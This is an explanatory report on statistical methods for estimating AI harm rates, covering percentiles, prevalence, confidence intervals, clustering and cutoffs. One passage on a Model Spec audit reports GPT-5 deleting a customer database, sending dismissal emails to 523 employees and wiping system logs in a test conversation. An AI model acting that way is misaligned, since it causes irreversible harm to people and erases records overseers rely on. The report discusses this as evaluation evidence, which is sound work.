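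Percentiles and prevalence are tied together by a simple rule:

P99 is below a cutoff exactly when the prevalence at that cutoff is 1% or less.

The same holds for P95 and 5%, or any other level. Approving models with a P99 below 7 therefore means approving those with at most 1% of outputs scoring 7 or more. This puts some models in the wrong class if the acceptable rate is not 1%. If the harm is so serious that only 0.1% is acceptable, the P99 rule wrongly approves every model with a rate between 0.1% and 1%, including D. If the harm is mild and 5% is acceptable, the rule wrongly rejects models with rates between 1% and 5%.

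Prevalence has weaknesses too. It misses differences in severity past the cutoff, as in populations A and B, and it depends on where the cutoff is. Lowering the cutoff from 7 to 6 raises C's prevalence from zero to 10%, which makes C look like the most harmful of the three and D the safest.

A percentile's main advantage is that it needs no agreed cutoff for harm. Evaluators who disagree about which outputs count as harmful can still compare two models by P99, or follow one model's P99 over time. This advantage disappears when someone has to decide whether a model passes, because a maximum allowed P99 is itself a cutoff.

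### Adding harmless outputs to a test

Suppose the evaluator of population A adds 1,000 outputs that all score 1, perhaps by including ordinary prompts to check that the model doesn't refuse them. The 20 outputs that score 9 are still there, but they now make up 1% of the total instead of 2%. P99 falls from 9 to 1, while prevalence only halves, from 2% to 1%. (Because the new share is exactly 1%, the alternative definition of a percentile mentioned earlier would still give 9, but a single further harmless output would bring that down to 1 as well.)

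Giving every model the same prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. The next table adds the same number of harmless outputs to A and to C.

| Harmless outputs added to each | P99 (A / C) | Prevalence at 7 (A / C) | Mean of the worst 1% (A / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 6 | 2% / 0% | 9 / 6 |
| 1,000 | 1 / 6 | 1% / 0% | 9 / 6 |
| 9,000 | 1 / 1 | 0.2% / 0% | 2.6 / 6 |

A has the higher P99 without the extra outputs, but C has the higher P99 with 1,000 of them, although neither model has changed. The tail mean is more stable, but it also reverses the models' order by the time the evaluator has added 9,000. Prevalence keeps the same order because adding the same number of harmless outputs to two sets of equal size divides both rates by the same number.

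SHARP's comparisons of models by tail mean could change if its prompt set had a different share of easy prompts. Abhishek and colleagues reasonably state that SHARP is not meant to estimate real-world harm rates, but that caveat does not cover comparisons between models.

Under a 1991 US rule on lead in drinking water, a supplier tests homes at high risk of contamination and must act if the 90th percentile is above 15 parts per billion. Common Dreams (2016) reports that a technician tested five homes in a Michigan condominium association in 2008 and found 115 parts per billion in one. A state official suggested taking at least five more samples. If five more homes had all tested low, nine of the ten would have been within the limit and the system would have complied, even with the contaminated home still in the data. The technician didn't take the extra samples, and the association had to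 notify its residents.

The city of Flint collected 71 samples in 2015, and SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) calculates their 90th percentile as 18, which is over the limit. State officials then told the city to drop two samples, with readings of 20 and 104, and the percentile fell to 13, below the limit. According to Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015), the officials said these samples violated the testing guidelines. A water expert at Virginia Tech accused the state of altering the test, but the state denied this.

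A prevalence rule that allowed 10% of readings to be above 15 would have given the same two verdicts, because eight of 71 readings (11.3%) were above 15 in the full sample and six of 69 (8.7%) were in the reduced sample. But the counts show that the change in verdict depended on two homes, whereas a reader could easily mistake a drop in the percentile from 18 to 13 for cleaner water.

Flint's compliance could also have depended on how the percentile was calculated. Dropping only one of the two samples would have left seven of 70 readings above 15, or exactly 10%. With 90% of homes within the limit, the city would have complied under the definition of a percentile used so far. But Michigan Public gives the 90th percentile in this case as 15.5, which is over the limit. No home had a reading of 15.5. It is the midpoint between 13 and 18, the two readings on either side of the 90% mark.

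Statistical software offers nine common formulas for a percentile, and many of them interpolate between neighbouring values. *Flint Water Crisis*, a supplementary page to a letter in the magazine *Significance*, gives code with counterexamples for eight of the nine, in which the percentile and the share of readings past the limit lead to different verdicts. An evaluator who sets a limit on P99 should therefore state the formula, particularly when the scores are whole numbers and a small change in the formula can move the result by several points.

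### Why subgroup percentiles don't combine

Evaluators often divide a test by topic, language or type of prompt and report a figure for each part. If the figures are prevalences, their weighted average is the overall prevalence. For example, rates of 2% on 1,000 hard prompts and 0% on 1,000 ordinary ones average to 1% overall. This works because the distribution function of a mixture (the share of values at or below each point) is the weighted sum of the distribution functions of its parts, as *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) notes.

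Percentiles don't have this property. Suppose the ordinary prompts yield only outputs that score 1, while 20 of the 1,000 outputs from the hard prompts score 9 and the rest score 1. P99 is then 9 for the hard prompts, 1 for the ordinary prompts, and 1 for the whole set. If 100 of the outputs from the hard prompts score 9 instead, the P99 of each subgroup stays the same, but the overall P99 rises to 9. A reader who knows only the subgroup percentiles and the number of prompts can't tell these cases apart. Averaging the two percentiles gives 5 in both cases, although no output received that score.

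Bernard and Vanduffel (2014), in *Quantile of a Mixture*, work out what a reader would need to know. If a share v of the outputs comes from one subgroup and the rest from another, the overall percentile at level p depends on the subgroups' percentiles at two other levels, α and β, which satisfy

v × α + (1 − v) × β = p

In the example, v is 0.5 and p is 0.99. The ordinary prompts never score above 1, so β is 1 and α is 0.98. The overall P99 is therefore the P98 of the hard prompts, which is 1 when there are 20 nines and 9 when there are 100. Finding α and β generally requires the full distribution of scores in each subgroup, and an evaluator who has those distributions can calculate the overall percentile directly.

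The overall P99 always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup P99s, so a model that passes in every subgroup also passes overall. But a model can pass overall and still fail badly on the hard prompts.

Engineers who monitor web servers run into the same problem with response times. In *Percentiles vs averages*, Brown describes two servers whose P99s average 550 milliseconds, although the P99 for all requests is 1,000. Tail means are not much easier to combine. According to *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models*, they can be averaged by weight if the subgroups share the same percentile value at the chosen level, but hard and easy prompts rarely will. In the example with 20 nines, the mean of the worst 1% is 9 for the hard prompts and 1 for the ordinary ones. Averaging the two gives 5, but the mean of the worst 1% of the whole set is 9.

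Combining prevalences is useful because test prompts rarely resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tests before release usually use prompts that developers choose because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Suppose a model fails on 5% of hard prompts and 0.02% of ordinary ones, and that one real prompt in 100 is hard. The expected failure rate in real use is then 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.07%, whereas the P99 for real use can't be calculated from the P99s of the two groups.

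The calculation requires a good estimate of the real mix, and without one a prevalence rate can mislead as much as a percentile. The benchmark whose political prompts Chouldechova and colleagues criticised has 160 prompts, and models complied with between 31% and 52% of the unaltered prompts. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was 80% to 94%. But several of the adult content prompts were innocuous too, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Adding more prompts like these would raise the overall rate without revealing any more harm.

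### Turns, conversations and repeated requests

A percentile can also jump when the evaluator changes the unit being scored. Suppose each turn of a conversation has a 0.9% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. The P99 for single turns is 0, because 99.1% of them score 0. In a conversation with two independent turns, the chance that at least one scores 10 is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%. This exceeds 1%, so the P99 of the conversation's total score is 10. Prevalence only roughly doubles, from 0.9% of turns to about 1.8% of conversations, because each conversation has two turns. P95 is still 0 for conversations of up to five turns, but it is 10 for conversations of six.

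The result also depends on whether failures occur together. If both turns always failed together, 0.9% of conversations would have a total of 20 and the rest would have 0. P99 for conversations would then be 0, even though each turn would be just as likely to fail as before and the failed conversations would be worse.

Value at risk has the same defect when a bank adds up its trades. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) cites a proof that the defect disappears far enough into the tail for most losses with heavy tails, meaning those where extreme values are fairly common. The proof doesn't cover scores on a ten-point scale, which have a fixed maximum and so can't have a heavy tail in this sense. Coarse scores aren't the only cause, since *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* gives an example of the defect with independent losses that vary continuously.

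Changing the unit can also change prevalence greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models. They counted answers scoring at least 0.75 on the StrongREJECT scale as harmful. First they collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer.

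| Model | Harmful requests answered in one try | Answered at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries even affected which model looked safer. With few tries per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave them to more. Such reversals can occur when one model's failures are concentrated in a few requests and another's are spread thinly over many. For example, if one model fails 10% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the others, it fails on 1% of requests with one try each, and fails at least once on at most 10% with any number of tries. A second model that fails 0.1% of the time on every request fails on 0.1% of requests with one try each, and at least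 once on nearly 100% with 10,000.

A percentile wouldn't avoid this. If an evaluator scored each request by its worst answer, P95 over the requests would be below 0.75 for four of the five models with one try per request, and at or above 0.75 for all five with 10,000 tries. Neither kind of figure means much unless the evaluator states what counts as one unit and how many tries each unit includes.

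### One audit, two rankings

An independent audit of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, reported both a violation rate and the severity of the worst violation. The auditors used Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which AI agents test a model in realistic multi-turn conversations. They ran about 197 conversations per model, and other AI models reviewed the suspicious conversations to confirm or reject each violation.

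| Model | Confirmed violations | Worst severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.6% | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.9% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 7.1% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 9 |

Ranking models by their most severe violation makes GPT-5 look worse than GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 had ten violations and GPT-4o had 23. This ranking depends on a single GPT-5 conversation, in which the model deleted a customer database, sent dismissal emails to 523 employees and wiped system logs after the user claimed everything was a simulation. The worst severity can also hide large differences in frequency. GPT-5.2 had the same worst severity at both reasoning settings, but about twice as many violations at the low setting.

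The choice of percentile also matters here. With 197 conversations, P99 is the second-highest score and P95 is the tenth-highest. If the violations that the auditors describe individually are each model's most severe, P99 is 9 for GPT-5 and 8 for GPT-4o, while P95 is at most 6 for GPT-5 and is 7 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 looks worse by P99 and better by P95. The auditors describe two violations with a severity of 8 or more for GPT-5 and six for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o had more failures of that severity as well as more failures overall. Labelling the worst 1% of conversations as violations would not have helped, because it would have caught at most two of GPT-5's ten violations and two of GPT-4o's 23.

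The audit's rates are uncertain. An appendix lists only six confirmed violations for GPT-5 and 17 for GPT-4o, which would make the rates 3.0% and 8.6%. In OpenAI's own tests against the same document, the failure rates were much higher, at 11% for GPT-5 Thinking and 28% for GPT-4o. OpenAI used different prompts and grading, and may have tested a different version of GPT-5. GPT-4o's failure rate ranges from 8.6% to 28% across the three sets of figures, but in each set it is between two and three times GPT-5's.

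## How do percentile, count-based and distributional estimates compare in precision?

A P99 of 6 or a prevalence of 2% usually comes from a few hundred or a few thousand scored outputs, and a second sample from the same model would give somewhat different figures. Percentiles and counts have much the same sampling error because both are read from the same distribution of scores, but the error looks very different on the score scale than on the prevalence scale. A distributional estimate, which fits a mathematical curve to all the scores, can be much more precise than either, but it can also be badly wrong in a way that more data doesn't fix.

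### Two readings of one curve

On the exceedance curve, prevalence is the height at a chosen cutoff, and P99 is the score where the height falls to 1%. A sample gives only an estimate of this curve, and the sampling error is an error in its height. The standard error is the typical size of that error. For n independent outputs and a true prevalence p, it is

standard error of a prevalence = √(p(1 − p) / n)

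An error in height becomes an error in score when it is divided by the steepness of the curve. The steepness is the density f, the share of outputs per unit of score around that point:

standard error of a percentile = √(q(1 − q) / n) / f(percentile)

With 1,000 outputs, the estimated share of outputs above the true P99 has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Dividing this by the rate at which the share falls as the score rises gives the standard error of P99. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share falls by about 2.7 points per standard deviation near P99, so P99 has a standard error of 0.12 standard deviations. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation has more extreme values. Its share falls about half as fast near P99, so the standard error of P99 rises to 0.22 standard deviations, although the standard error of the share is unchanged.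 A percentile estimate is therefore less precise where scores are sparse, as they usually are among the worst outputs.

The second formula fails on a 1 to 10 rubric, because whole-number scores have no density. Ranks work on any scale. Among 1,000 independent outputs, about ten should score above the true P99, and in more than 95% of samples the number is between 4 and 17. The true P99 should therefore lie between the 18th-highest and the 4th-highest score in the sample. (Ties make this interval more cautious, if anything.)

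Suppose Population D from earlier, with 992 outputs that score 1 and eight that score 10, is a sample of 1,000 from a larger population. The 95% interval for P99 runs from the 18th-highest score, which is 1, to the 4th-highest, which is 10, so it covers the entire scale. The prevalence at a cutoff of 7 is 0.8%, with an interval from about 0.35% to 1.6%. The two intervals are consistent, because P99 is low if the true share is under 1% and high if it is over 1%, and either is plausible given the sample. Although the P99 interval is uninformative here, a developer can still learn from the prevalence interval that between one output in 290 and one in 64 is harmful.

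With ten times as much data, the problem reverses. If 80 of 10,000 outputs score 10, the interval for prevalence runs from about 0.6% to just under 1%. The upper end of the P99 interval is now the 81st-highest score, which is 1, so the interval shrinks to a single point. A reader could mistake this for near-perfect precision, even though P99 does not reflect the 80 outputs with the worst possible score. On coarse scales, the width of a percentile's interval is a poor guide to how much the evaluator knows about harm.

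### When the sample contains no harm

If none of n outputs is harmful, the estimated prevalence is zero and so is its standard error, but the true rate may well be above zero. The usual remedy is the rule of three. It finds the highest rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If none of n outputs is harmful, the result is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3/n. A clean run of 100 conversations is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs. A single harmful output raises the limit to about 4.7/n. OpenAI's monitor flagged no behaviour at the highest severity in 54,218 simulated coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, so the rate of flags at that level is below about one in 18,000 if the tasks are independent.

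A sample also needs at least 299 outputs for its highest score to be an upper bound on P99 with 95% confidence. For P95, 59 outputs are enough.

Many evaluations use the textbook 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the formula performs worse when harm is rare. If the true rate is 1%, about 37% of samples of 100 contain no harmful output. Each of those samples gives a zero-width interval at 0, which misses the true rate, so the textbook interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The bootstrap has the same defect, because resampling a set with no harmful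 outputs never produces one.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which moves the estimate slightly towards 50% and can't fall below zero. The other is a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. After k harmful outputs in n, its limits come from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For population D, both run from 0.41% to 1.57%, while the textbook interval runs from 0.25% to 1.35%. An older "exact" method gives the 0.35% to 1.6% mentioned above. It is a little wider than necessary, which is acceptable when the aim is to avoid understating a risk.

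### Fitting a distribution to all the scores

Counting throws away information. An output that scores just under the cutoff counts the same as one with the lowest possible score, though a crowd of near misses suggests that worse outputs are likely. A distributional estimate uses every score. In its simplest form, the evaluator calculates the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, assumes that they follow a normal distribution, and works out what share of that distribution lies past the cutoff:

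estimated prevalence = 1 − Φ((cutoff − mean) / standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.

Nutrition surveys have used this calculation for decades under the name PROBIT. The World Health Organization described it in 1995 as an alternative to counting the children whose weight for their height falls below a threshold (Blanton and Bilukha, 2013, *The PROBIT approach in estimating the prevalence of wasting*). Surveys in a crisis are slow and expensive, so a method that needs fewer children is attractive.

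In medical research, *Dichotomising continuous data while retaining statistical power using a distributional approach* (Peacock, Sauzet and colleagues, 2012) develops a version of the distributional method for comparing two groups. Doctors find a difference in the share of patients past a threshold easier to interpret than a difference in averages, but counting patients makes the comparison less precise. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* (Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock, 2015) gives an example with birthweights. Babies of 983 non-smokers averaged 3,452 grams, and those of 494 smokers averaged 3,267. The share of babies under 2,500 grams, estimated from fitted normal curves, was 2.5 percentage points higher among smokers, with a standard error of 0.4 points. At these rates, counting the babies under 2,500 grams would have given a standard error of about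 1.0 points.

The next table shows the gain for 1,000 independent scores drawn from a normal distribution, when the evaluator estimates both the mean and the standard deviation from the sample.

| Cutoff | True prevalence | Standard error by counting | Standard error by normal fit | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2.28% | 0.47 points | 0.30 points | 2.5-fold |
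| 3 standard deviations above the mean | 0.13% | 0.12 points | 0.03 points | 12-fold |

Variance, the square of the standard error, is inversely proportional to sample size, so fitting a distribution to 1,000 scores gives the same precision as counting about 2,500 scores at the first cutoff and 12,000 at the second. Fitting reduces the variance of a percentile estimate by the same factor as that of a prevalence estimate at the same point on the curve. For P99 of normal scores, that factor is 3.8.

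Some published gains are larger because they treat the standard deviation as known. The standard error in Chis Ster, Phillips and colleagues (2021), *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, is calculated this way, and on the same assumption the reductions in the table would be about 8-fold and 69-fold. In Blanton and Bilukha's theoretical calculation for a prevalence of 10%, the interval from counting was 1.7 times as wide as the interval from fitting. The expected ratio falls to about 1.3 when the standard deviation is also estimated. Their simulations did estimate it, and the ratio ranged from 1.0 to about 1.5 in samples of 500 from ten populations built from real surveys, which is consistent with the lower figure.

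Chis Ster and colleagues applied the distributional approach to harm in drug trials, a setting closer to AI evaluation. They compared the shares of patients with abnormal results on ten blood tests from three trials of a drug for asthma and lung disease. The distributional method flagged three of the blood tests as possible signs of harm, while a standard statistical test on the counts flagged one. This fits the expected gain in precision but doesn't show that the two extra signals were real. Chis Ster and colleagues present them as leads for further study.

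### When the shape is wrong

The gain depends on the scores having the shape that the evaluator assumed. If they instead follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance as the normal distribution in the table, about 0.6% of outputs lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, but a normal fit puts the share at 0.13%. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, because the estimate converges on 0.13%. Beyond about 300 outputs, plain counting has a smaller typical error than the normal fit.

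Checking the fit at a lower cutoff, where there are more outputs to count, wouldn't reveal the problem. At two standard deviations, the normal fit gives 2.3% and the true rate is 2.5%, a gap well within the sampling error of 1,000 outputs. The fit saves the most data at high cutoffs, but a wrong shape also distorts the estimate most there, and the evaluator has the fewest outputs to check it against. This weakness matters even more for levels of harm that no output in the sample has reached, which require separate methods.

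The nutrition research shows that a larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. In one of Blanton and Bilukha's populations, based on a 2007 survey in Nepal, 4.2% of children were wasted, and the fit overestimated this by about 0.9 points whether the sample had 100 children or 500. In another, based on a 2010 survey, it underestimated a rate of 8.1% by about 1.2 points, so no single correction could fix both. A test for normality didn't identify the populations with large errors. The 2007 survey passed but had the largest error relative to its true rate, while three Somali surveys failed and had relative errors of only about 3 to 6%.

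Whether the fit is more accurate than counting can depend on the sample size. For the 2007 population, the fit's typical error, including both bias and random error, is 2.7 points with 50 children, slightly below the 2.8 for counting. With 500 children, counting is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 1.2 for the fit.

Frison, Kerac and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *A novel, efficient method for estimating the prevalence of acute malnutrition*, drawing 681,600 simulated surveys from 852 real ones. They measured malnutrition by upper-arm circumference. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true rate of severe malnutrition, which averaged 2.2%.

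| Children in survey | Counting | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35.4% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 55.3% | 91.1% |
| 100 | 75.2% | 88.7% |
| 200 | 89.6% | 84.5% |

Counting performs very poorly in small surveys, probably because many of them contain no severe case and so yield an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval would have avoided much of this problem. The normal fit does well in small surveys but worse in larger ones, because its intervals narrow while the bias of its estimate stays the same. Frison and colleagues conclude that the fit has a clear advantage, which is fair for surveys of 50 children but much less so for surveys of 200.

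Harm scores are usually skewed, with most outputs near the bottom of the scale and a few far above it. In simulations by Sauzet and colleagues, mild skew had little effect on estimates from a fitted normal distribution. Under strong skew, the 95% intervals still contained the true difference between two groups about 95% of the time with 20 people per group. With 500 per group, this coverage fell to between 48% and 83% in the middle half of their scenarios. Fitting a skew-normal distribution, which has a third parameter for asymmetry, raised coverage back to about 95% when the data followed that distribution, but it did worse than the normal fit when the skew was slight.

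An evaluator can also transform the scores, for example by taking logarithms, and fit a normal curve to the result. If the evaluator transforms the cutoff too and the transformation keeps the scores in order, the share past the cutoff doesn't change. This suits harm scores, whose order is more trustworthy than their spacing. But the estimate still depends on how well the curve fits the transformed scores. When Sauzet and colleagues compared rates of premature birth among first-time and other mothers, the normal fit to transformed data gave a difference of 1.9 percentage points, with an interval that excluded zero. The skew-normal fit to the original data gave 1.0 points, with an interval that included zero.

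No transformation helps when most scores are identical. In population A, 980 outputs score 1 and 20 score 9, so the mean is 1.16 and the standard deviation is 1.12. A normal fit puts about one output in ten million at or above 7, while the true figure is one in 50. If the evaluator instead counted the outputs that score above 1 and fitted a curve only to those, the curve would be based on just 20 scores, and the 2% would still have a count's sampling error. On a scale with ten values, the most flexible possible fit estimates a separate share for each value, which is the same as counting. Distributional estimates therefore make more sense for finely graded scores, such as a classifier's probabilities, than for a rubric on which a safe model nearly always scores 1.

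### Bounds on the whole curve

An estimate can use all the scores without assuming a shape for their distribution. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) calculates an upper limit for every percentile at once, so that with 95% confidence the whole true curve lies below the limit. From this it can derive limits for any percentile, for a tail mean or for a measure of inequality between users.

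They demonstrated it by choosing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They tried 20 candidates on 3,500 user queries, scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1, and kept only those whose 92.5th percentile score was, with 95% confidence, at most 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful replies failed this test, so they chose the most helpful one that passed. On a separate set of queries, the rejected prompt exceeded the limit and the chosen one stayed within it.

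Requiring P92.5 to be at most 0.05 means allowing at most 7.5% of replies to score above 0.05, which an evaluator could check with a count and an interval for one proportion. The bound on the whole curve helps when the evaluator needs several percentiles or a tail mean, but it is looser because it has to hold at every point. The simplest version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, allows the same vertical error at every point on the curve. With 3,500 outputs that error is 2.1 percentage points, so the upper limit for P92.5 is the sample's P94.6, whereas a rank-based limit for P92.5 alone would be about the sample's P93.2. For P99, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound gives no limit below the top of the scale until the sample reaches about 15,000 outputs. Zollo and colleagues used the Berk–Jones bound, which is tighter in the tail.

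These guarantees apply only to queries like those in the sample. When Zollo and colleagues moved from ordinary queries to deliberately harmful ones, median toxicity was 0.00083, slightly above the limit of 0.00078 calculated from the ordinary queries. They corrected for the change by giving more weight to the ordinary queries that most resembled the harmful ones. Median toxicity was below the new limit of 0.015, but that limit was almost 19 times the actual value.

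### Repeated samples of the same prompt

Every method so far assumes that the outputs are independent. Twenty answers to one prompt are not, because some prompts draw out harm much more readily than others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike they are. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts, so it is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. With n outputs in all and m samples per prompt,

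design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Suppose an evaluator samples each of 50 prompts 20 times, and the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is 0.5. The design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 outputs give only as much precision as about 95 independent ones, and the true standard error is more than three times what the simple formula gives. Taking more samples per prompt would hardly help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that when one item is rated repeatedly, the effective number of repeats can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. In this example the limit is two per prompt, or 100 in total. Sampling 100 prompts once each would give more precision than sampling these 50 prompts 20 times each.

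Correlations between responses to the same prompt are often below 0.5 in real evaluations, but they still reduce precision. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was 0.171, so the responses gave only as much precision as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individual people, had a correlation of 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, so its 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

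Clustering is especially misleading when harm is rare. Suppose that one prompt in 50 yields a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. Prevalence is then 1%, and the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is about 0.5. An evaluator who picks 50 prompts at random has a 36% chance of picking none of the bad ones and so finding no harm in 1,000 outputs. Applying the rule of three to the 1,000 outputs would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harm, less than a third of the true rate. Applying it to the 50 prompts would give an upper bound of 6% on the share of bad prompts, which is correct but much less reassuring.

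Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how a rate per prompt can be confused with a rate per response. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact interval from 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful response, the rate per response in this sample could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, before accounting for sampling error.

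Prompts can also be related to one another, because evaluators often write many variations on a few scenarios, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the next. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics problems, where one template can generate many versions of a question. The standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten versions from each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, but the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

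The usual correction is to calculate the standard error from whole groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that this tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The correction needs a fair number of groups, though. With only ten templates, resampling whole templates raised Qiu's figure only to 85%, short of 95%. Estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the interval to match worked better, reaching 93% to 98% for average scores on the more concentrated designs. For a score based on the best of 16 attempts, however, the same fix reached only 76% with ten templates. Harm measures based on the worst of many attempts have the same structure, so their intervals may be too narrow even after a correction.

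Repeated sampling is still useful for showing which prompts a model handles inconsistently. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and three responses raised this to 95%. Using the same prompts also helps when comparing two models. A difficult prompt tends to raise both models' harm scores, so subtracting one score from the other for each prompt removes much of the variation. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. *Who Gets Named* notes that widening the comparison's margin of error by the design effect would be a mistake, because the clustering makes the comparison more precise.

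### The same prompts or prompts like them

How much clustering matters depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the test. The guidance is about correct answers, but the same distinction applies to rates of harm.

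With 50 prompts and 20 samples each, the precision of a prevalence estimate depends on whether the evaluator wants the rate for those prompts or for similar prompts in general. If the evaluator cares only about those 50, perhaps to see whether an update changed the model's answers to them, the only source of error is variation among answers to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5 between those answers, the 1,000 outputs are then equivalent to 2,000 independent ones, and at a prevalence of 1% the standard error is 0.2 percentage points. If the evaluator wants the rate for similar prompts in general, differences between prompts also add error. The same outputs are then equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.0 percentage point.

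NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, states that an ordinary interval that treats each question's result as a single data point is valid for the wider population of questions but too wide for the fixed test. It adds that two models can differ significantly on the fixed test but not across the wider population.

Keller and colleagues suggest using generalized linear mixed models to narrow the intervals for the wider population. These estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model, and they separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages but with narrower intervals. They need more assumptions, usually including that question difficulties are normally distributed. For harm, that assumption would be doubtful if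 most prompts never produce a harmful answer and a few do so half the time. Bowyer and colleagues tried several methods on small sets of related questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should. But they generated the test data from the same kind of model, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when its assumptions are wrong.

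## How should the cutoff or the percentile level be chosen?

Collecting more outputs reduces sampling error but not the effect of the harm cutoff. In a large study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, moving the cutoff by one severity level changed one of the prevalence rates about fiftyfold.

### One week of conversations, three cutoffs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave users less able to think and act for themselves. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of risk. Reality distortion means the conversation could give the user false beliefs. Value judgment distortion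 means the user hands moral judgments to the AI, and action distortion means the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a romantic message exactly as Claude wrote it.

Severe reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the mild level of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70, and a chart gives approximate rates for the moderate level. Adding the rates from severe down to mild gives three points on each exceedance curve.

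| Kind of risk | Mild or worse | Moderate or worse | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 2.2% | 0.49% | 0.076% |
| Value judgment distortion | 2.0% | 0.52% | 0.048% |
| Action distortion | 3.0% | 0.90% | 0.017% |

Action distortion is the rarest of the three if only severe cases count, but the most common if moderate cases count too. A team deciding which problem to work on first could reach opposite conclusions from the same ratings.

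Sharma and colleagues use both cutoffs. Their headline finding counts only severe cases, which occur in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Their comparison of topics counts moderate and severe cases together, and finds some risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The matching figure for all topics is between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how often the three kinds of risk occur in the same conversation. Comparing the 8% with the headline figure instead would make conversations about relationships and lifestyle seem 80 times riskier than average.

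Readers of the study asked how much the three kinds overlap. If they never occur together, about one conversation in 700 is severe in some way, which is more than one in 1,000. If they overlap completely, the figure is one in 1,300.

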